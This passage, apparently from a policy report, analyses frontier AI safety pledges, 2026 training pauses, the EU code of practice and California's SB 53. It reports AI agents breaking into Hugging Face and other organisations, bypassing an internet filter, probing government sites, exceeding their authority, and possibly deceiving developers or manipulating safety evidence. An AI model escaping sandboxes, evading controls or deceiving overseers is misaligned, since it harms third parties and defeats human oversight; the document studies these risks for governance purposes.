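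Some people felt misled. Anthropic's earlier policies included the exception, but many readers had understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund say the company did not correct them. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. It currently chooses those goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports.

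After studying the policy more closely, Williams and Freund came to view it more favourably, particularly because they thought the roadmap and the Risk Reports would make Anthropic more open. They were less worried than some others about the loss of the pledge, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the pledge had always had an exception. They thought Anthropic could keep the pledge and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to play down the risk its models added, and they thought dropping the pledge openly was the most honest option. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

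This is a good argument against a pledge that nobody can enforce, but a weaker one against a pledge with an outside judge, because the company would not decide whether a model had crossed the line. Version 3.0 also complicates the prediction that developers weaken their commitments when a rival catches up, because Anthropic says it acted before rivalry had forced it to choose.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

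OpenAI had written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025. According to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company may change its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

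A clause like this reduces what Askell and colleagues call exposure, the loss a company suffers if it is careful and its rival is not. This may make companies more willing to make promises. But if several companies have such clauses, one careless release can give all of them a reason to relax, and each relaxation can then justify another. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether its rival's system was dangerous and its protections inadequate. Requiring a public announcement would at least let others dispute that judgement.

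### When companies held back in 2026

In the second half of 2026, both companies stopped some of their work.

| Made public | What stopped | What came before | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls | Tests that could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Release of Astra began on 3 September |
| 18 August | Some of OpenAI's training of its latest models | A break-in by its agents at another company | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
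| 31 August | Anthropic's riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Breaches of three organisations by its models | Several weeks |
| By 25 September | Other training, testing and tool use with OpenAI's most capable models | An agent that got past an internet filter | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI's October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its authority | Shelved |

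On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, after several days of evaluations, it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Reuters reported the partial pause in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at that level. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

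The threshold therefore led OpenAI to warn the public, tighten its controls and restrict the product. But OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new controls, whereas a reader of the 2025 framework might have expected all development of such a model to stop. The release began 27 days after the warning, and the company itself decided its safeguards were good enough.

The other stoppages followed accidents or bad behaviour by models. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It later paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) on models it was preparing for release. Axios reported this in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the date its largest run restarted.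 Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

News agencies disagree about what prompted OpenAI to pause model training in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributes the pause to an agent in training that got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links it to incidents during the summer. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably kept to what it was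 authorised to do.

These events are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the race models, in which no company slows down while its rivals are close. They also suggest that a written pledge matters less than one might think, since Anthropic paused some of its training six months after dropping its pledge. Visible failures seem to have influenced the companies more than thresholds did, perhaps because a break-in at another organisation is harder to dismiss than an ambiguous test result. Five cases at two companies are too few to be conclusive, and most of the pauses with a known end lasted only weeks.

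Outsiders could check very little of this. They could see that a company had not released a product, but they had to rely on the companies' announcements about pauses in training. Regulators and rivals could not independently confirm that a training run had stopped, or that the company had not moved the work to another project. That may change if both companies keep their September promise to let outside evaluators work inside them, an arrangement that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in an essay.

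### Safety cases and the White House accord

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to present a safety case before a frontier training run could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The proposal would reverse the burden of proof in if-then commitments, which let work continue unless tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Developers would instead have to stop unless they could show that continuing was safe.

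If-then commitments and safety cases differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it was in Anthropic's biology tests. An inconclusive result would be a reason to reject a safety case, but it does not by itself trigger an if-then commitment. A cautious company may add safeguards anyway.

Much then depends on who judges the argument. Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety at certain thresholds, but it concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are adequate. It also warns that AI systems may soon do much of the research behind a safety assessment and could be able to manipulate the evidence. A judge would need the skill and access to detect such manipulation, and few organisations outside the companies have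 both.

President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a less demanding accord at the White House on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The auditors might fill one of the gaps in the companies' own policies by letting outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only its reputation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

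Governments have also begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a separate document explaining how its practices meet the laws of California and the European Union, and Anthropic has one too. Both companies keep their older, voluntary policies for what they do beyond the law, so regulators may not be able to enforce the promises in them.

### When prevention fails

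Most of these policies aim to stop a dangerous model from causing harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they neglect how companies, governments and other organisations should respond together if that fails. Even prevention that worked 99% of the time would sometimes fail, and a company acting alone cannot contain a failure that spreads to others. Hugging Face, for instance, disclosed the July break-in four days before OpenAI found that its agents were the likely cause.

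Mengesha describes crises for which the policies have no clear trigger or response. A model might copy itself out of a company's systems but fail to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. A cyberattack might disable a biological laboratory's safety procedures. The organisations involved would then be discussing their plans for the first time, or would have to act without knowing how the others would decide.

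Other fields prepare for emergencies in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The IAEA has a standard system for classifying nuclear incidents, so people in different countries do not have to agree on terms during an emergency. AI developers have little reason to pay for such preparations, just as they have little reason to pay for safety testing. Vague plans also leave managers free to decide later what to do.

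Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. Independent experts would describe a set of possible emergencies. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut a system down. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and they could deposit money that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

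The registry would extend the if-then commitment from one company to many and add a penalty. Nobody has tried it for AI, and it shares some problems with the companies' policies. An authority could seize a deposit only if it could establish that the trigger had occurred, and the triggers Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for themselves were often hard to judge. Companies might also refuse to reveal weaknesses in their systems, so Mengesha would let the authority restrict who can read the plans. He accepts that the registry could not guarantee cooperation, but argues that it should be compared with the present arrangement, in which the organisations would have to improvise.

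## Europe's code of practice and the attempt to require a risk culture

The European Union has written some of the duties in companies' voluntary safety policies into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers specific to such models. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it also promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", so the code tests whether a regulator can require such a culture.

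### What signatories promise

Independent experts spent nine months drafting the code's chapter on severe risks. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, put online by the campaigning non-profit Future of Life Institute, contains ten commitments. Most cover the same topics as frontier safety policies. Commitment 8 is about how the company organises itself, and it has three parts.

Measure 8.1 requires a signatory to assign responsibilities, including the job of supporting and monitoring its risk management. The signatory must also choose a party, such as a chief audit executive or a board subcommittee, to assure the board that this work is adequate, and an internal audit team must support that party. In smaller companies, the board can make periodic checks instead.

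Under Measure 8.2, the people with these responsibilities must get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. All four are compulsory, because the chapter's glossary states that a list introduced by "including" is a minimum.

Measure 8.3, on culture, is looser. Signatories must take appropriate steps to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. This is much weaker than the 1991 nuclear definition, which made safety "an overriding priority". The measure then lists seven indicators of a healthy culture as "examples" joined by "and/or", so no single one is compulsory. It also doesn't specify how anyone would check them.

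| Indicator in the code | Evidence an inspector would probably need |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | Internal messages, interviews |
| Staff can question decisions about risk | Records of decisions, interviews |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Rules on pay and promotion, reporting lines |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so | Survey questions, response rates and results |
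| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | The reports and what followed |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The policy and the notices |
| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks | Personnel records, accounts from current and former staff |

An inspector could check the annual notice from paperwork alone. The other indicators depend on how people behave, and several resemble the signs on the nuclear panel's list.

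The chapter's rules on serious incidents support the same aim. Signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make a company's lawyers more willing to approve a report. Signatories must file a first report within two days if a model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must later add an analysis of the causes and any related patterns they have noticed, such as near misses.

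### Who signed, and what the code can enforce

Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission later listed 21 companies, including Anthropic, and noted that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the 21 are small firms, and that chapter may never apply to them. Its drafters assumed that only five to fifteen developers would have systemic-risk duties.

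Meta refused to sign any of the code, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". xAI criticised the chapters it did not sign for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also reported that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories. The AI Act still applies to all these companies, but a developer may show that it complies by means other than the code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

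Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government saw these benefits as pressure and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might also shape what people expect of developers outside Europe.

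For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. A year earlier, the chapter's chairs had called for 200 people to implement the Act, including 100 in the AI safety unit of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers. They also wanted faster hiring and higher pay for technical experts, as in Britain's AI Security Institute.

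The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs had recommended because they thought existing legal protection was too limited.

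The Commission probably could not fine a company for a bad culture alone. The fines are for breaking the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act lists duties such as testing models, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents, but it does not mention culture. A signatory that ignored Measure 8.3 would break its commitment and might lose the benefits of signing, but to fine it, the Commission would probably have to link the neglect to a breach of one of the listed duties.

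### The first enforcement case

The summer's break-ins by AI agents were the Commission's first serious test. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, confirmed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she had convened the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, and that the AI Office, on the panel's advice, asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

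The word "investigation" may overstate what has happened so far. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that each company received two requests for information and that the replies arrived on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

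The companies may argue that the law does not apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Some say it covers only models already on the market, since it exempts research. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the European market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the break-ins could also show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

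The code's wording supports the Commission's position. By signing the code, both companies accepted that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law it helps companies to follow, so a court might still rule in the companies' favour.

The reported questions cover how many incidents occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the developers have since changed their risk assessments. None is about culture, although culture could matter a great deal here. KultureGeek attributes Anthropic's three break-ins to a configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that helped Anthropic run tests. The mistake gave the model real internet access. An inspector looking at culture would ask whether anyone had noticed something odd beforehand, whether they felt able to stop the test, and what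 happened to them if they did.

### Scoring culture from documents

Outside researchers cannot ask those questions, so they have tried to judge culture from what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria, three of which concern culture. "Tone from the top" requires language showing a strong commitment to managing risk. "Risk culture" requires a promise to build one, or elements of it such as training and safety drills. "Speak-up culture" requires clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to keep staff discussing breaches of the policy.

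Each criterion gets a grade from 0% to 100%, and vague language such as "we may consider" lowers the grade. The three grades count equally towards the culture score.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 47% |
| Nvidia | 25% | 75% | 10% | 37% |
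| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Anthropic got its 90% for promising staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation and a route to the board if the complaint was about the executive in charge of the policy. It also promised not to use contracts to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not rule out retaliation. Nvidia did best on risk culture, with regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers describe early signs of trouble.

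These grades hardly affect a company's total score. Culture makes up 10% of the governance score, and governance makes up 25% of the total, so a company that went from 0% to 100% on culture would gain 2.5 points out of 100.

xAI shows how little a good score may mean. It came second on culture and last on treating risks, with 5%. Part of its culture score came from the statement that it "seriously considers safety and security". The same study reports that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had promised to share its test results. Between February and August 2025 xAI also changed several promises in its policy from "would" to "may".

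The grades could also be too low. Google DeepMind says its policy complements Google's other safety practices, which the graders did not count. The graders also admit that a promise can score well even if the process behind it is poor. They work for SaferAI, a non-profit, and disclose that it helped to write G42's policy. Their grades for Anthropic predate the policy it adopted in February 2026.

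Other indices use broader evidence and reach different rankings. The study gives Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers, gives them 5% and 20%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which has 33 indicators, also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Both indices count evidence such as safety research and the reports that accompany new models. This evidence gives a fuller picture of a company's safety work, but we can still learn little from it about how the company responds when an engineer objects to a release date.

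Anonymous staff surveys would give a better picture of a company's risk culture. The code lists them only as an example of an indicator, so companies do not have to run one or publish the results. Surveys can also miss problems, because members of a small safety team may worry that their answers will identify them, employees with valuable shares have a reason to be optimistic, and people who resigned over safety are no longer there to answer.

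### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators judge safety culture by visiting plants and watching people work. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for around two weeks. The team usually includes experienced staff from other companies. They watch crews in the control room and in a simulator, follow maintenance jobs, read the plant's records of faults and interview people at every level. They can see whether a supervisor welcomes an awkward question and whether a crew stops when an instrument gives a strange reading.

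The team then reports to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and the institute grades the plant. It keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives in the industry learn how their plants compare, so a poor result is embarrassing. It can also be expensive, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. A government regulator with the power to close a plant backs up the institute.

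The operators cooperated because an accident at one plant threatened all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, companies feared that a second serious accident would turn the public against nuclear power. American law also requires the operators of all other reactors to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. And since most operators sold electricity in separate regions in 1979, they did not lose customers by helping another company run its plant safely.

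AI developers share some of this exposure. In her speech to the scientific panel, Virkkunen mentioned incidents involving Google DeepMind and Meta as well as the two companies under investigation. A disaster at any developer could bring strict rules for all of them. But they have no common insurance fund, and they compete directly, so a modest scandal at one may send its customers to another. Few would let a rival's engineers watch their researchers for two weeks, so an AI version would probably need independent reviewers, who would know less about the work.

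Peer review can fail as well. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. The damage had built up over years while both the institute and the regulator were visiting the plant. The company concluded that it had put production ahead of safety.

### Does required culture become paperwork?

Companies may respond to Measure 8.3 by writing a policy, sending an annual notice and running a survey, without otherwise changing how they work. METR's (2025) outline of a safety framework based on the code includes "Promotion of a healthy risk culture" as a heading, between the allocation of resources and the response to incidents. A company could easily fill that section with a paragraph and, judging by the grades for xAI, the paragraph could look quite good.

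Stricter enforcement could make the problem worse. If the Commission punished companies for poor survey results, managers would have a reason to seek flattering answers. Counts of internal reports are also hard to interpret, since a low number may mean that little is going wrong or that employees are afraid to report problems. Such figures are more useful as a guide to where to investigate than as grounds for fines.

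On the other hand, several of the indicators concern acts that a rule can govern, such as whether a company demoted an engineer who reported a problem, or whether it answered the report. Paperwork helps here because it provides evidence. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions about risk and show them to the AI Office on request, and an employee who knows that the official account is false can now tell the office. The chapter also states that its measures should be read in light of their purpose, which weakens a company's defence that it technically complied with the text.

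These replies are persuasive only if someone does the checking. The Commission can request information, evaluate models and restrict them, but none of these powers is equivalent to watching people work for two weeks. It could still learn a good deal by asking signatories for their survey results, their rules for setting bonuses, and what happened to a sample of internal reports. A company that cares about safety should already have most of this information, which would be harder to produce for a company that has only written about safety culture.

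## Compulsory disclosure and outside audit: California's law and the bills built on it

California requires less of frontier developers than Europe does. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety plan of their own design, follow it and not mislead anyone about it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. No other state had yet passed a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

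SB 53 was a compromise. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. That bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, build a "kill switch" and accept clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An early version of SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030. Legislators removed that requirement, a penalty of up to $10 million and other provisions to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee.

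### Who must disclose what

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law, which appears in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates five main disclosure duties.

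| What the developer discloses | Which developers | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Large | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Public |
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses | All | By the time of release | Public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large | By the time of release | Public |
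| Summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Large | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | State emergency services office |
| Critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same office; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect their model weights. The law sets no capability threshold and requires no particular safeguard, but it does require developers to follow the framework they publish.

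The law is about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

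The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow as well. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

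Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer has to report critical incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

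SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers.

### Trust but verify

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group to propose a better approach. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the vetoed bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group's 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, introduced the approach known as "trust but verify".

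Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law in *Trust but Verify*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how to implement it. AI changes so fast that legislating early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Companies have much of the technical expertise. The state therefore trusts them to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and gives government bodies the power to check that evidence. Legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

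California's law, SB 53, relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company is following its framework and has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the 2025 report, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources.

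Publishing everything would create its own dangers, and SB 53 deals with these in two ways. First, a developer can redact information from a public document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Suppose a company finds that its model can break into the control systems of power stations. It could publish that the model passed a hacking threshold, describe its safeguards in general terms, and leave out the flaws that the model exploited. It would have to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it safely could, and keep the full version for five years.

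SB 53 does not require the company to send that full version to the state. An official who suspected that a redaction hid poor test results would probably have to open an investigation to find out.

The second method is confidential filing, which covers incidents and the risks of models in internal use. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries, and the public cannot obtain these or the incident reports through a records request. Confidentiality makes sense for details that could help an attacker. The emergency services office must publish anonymised totals each year, but these may have to be quite vague, because SB 53 covers so few companies that even a short description of an incident could reveal which one was involved.

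### What happened in the first year

California has not published an official count of the reports that developers filed in 2026. The emergency services office runs a portal for them, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but its annual summaries don't begin until January 2027. The clearest evidence so far comes from events outside the reporting system.

OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the year's best-known incident, its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. Only the deception category could still have applied, and under the interpretation in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

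However, the exclusion covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. A lawyer for the state could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than just exploited a flaw in its systems, and that the deception demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI told the public and law enforcement about the attack anyway.

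Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in the autumn (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He later said the company had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer cases (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Some of these incidents may have been minor, but SB 53 gave the state no general right to hear about them. The law was intended to gather evidence about new risks, so it seems to have missed much of the evidence on loss of control.

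Outsiders have also accused OpenAI of breaking the law's rules on safety frameworks. The first dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI rated the model High for hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

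OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

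Under SB 53, a company benefits from writing vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it does not excuse a company for breaking its framework. A court would still have to decide what the framework required.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, which Forlini (2026) covered in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Anyone can see whether a company has published a document, so this kind of claim is much easier to check, and the duty to publish summaries is probably easier to enforce than the duty to follow a framework.

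On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. The grounds, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, are public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than SB 53 and apply whether or not anyone was injured. They also let the state seek more than a fine. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

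Bonta blamed the attack on "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. He also accused the company of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI replied that every major developer had found the same problem and that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out. The company said it had published detailed findings, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

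Singer, Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They think California needs more capable evaluators, better information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that automates AI research. They think the state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be, which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort the reports they receive.

### Other states, and a market for auditors

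New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and credited California's law as its basis. Legislators then planned to rewrite much of it to match SB 53 more closely. At the signing, her office described a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Audits were the main element California had dropped from its bill, and its first draft would have introduced them in 2030.

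An audit requirement needs competent auditors, and California passed two laws in 2026 to help create them. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 provides for "independent verification organisations", outside bodies that a government approves to assess a developer's models and safety practices. The state must certify these organisations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Newsom has ordered state agencies to move faster on both laws.

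An earlier version of SB 813 would have created two sets of standards, one for compliance with existing law and a higher one for developers whose safety substantially exceeded that minimum. Ordinary auditors would have assessed the first. The verification organisations, which a California Assembly analysis called "effectively super-auditors", would also have assessed the second. A developer might seek the higher rating to reassure customers. But a developer with poor practices has little reason to volunteer, so such a scheme may mostly attract developers whose practices are already good.

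### The November 2026 report

After the summer's break-ins, Newsom asked state agencies to recommend stronger laws. The state's Government Operations Agency, working with four outside experts and the emergency services office, prepared *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It recommends requirements to replace much of the trust that the "trust but verify" approach relies on.

| | SB 53 | November 2026 proposals |
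|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each company writes its own | The state sets a minimum |
| Outside assessment | The company describes how it uses outsiders | Compulsory, by licensed organisations, during training, development and release |
| What the state receives | Summaries and incident reports | The verifiers' unredacted findings as well |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Incidents covered | Mainly those involving death, injury or catastrophe | A wider range |
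| A dangerous model | No power to stop it | Emergency shutdown orders |

The verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests and assess developers continuously. The state could revoke a verifier's licence if it lost its independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters. The governor's office presented compulsory outside oversight as a new idea in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which suggests that SB 813 and AB 1405 do not by themselves require developers to be assessed.

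UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how the emergency power would work. To use it, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, and they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would lift the order when the danger had passed, and the emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

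Developers would also have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut their models down. Without that ability, a company could not carry out an order to do so. A shutdown mechanism can stop copies in the company's own data centres, but not copies that others run from public or stolen weights.

Neither the order nor the shorter deadline would have helped much in July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack when OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If the 48 hours ran from discovery, as the current 15 days do, OpenAI could still have reported the attack after it was public. A duty to monitor agents during tests would have been more useful, and the state could include one in its minimum standards.

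The recommendations have no force until the legislature acts. It returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. The report also proposes a cap on AI that designs its own successors.

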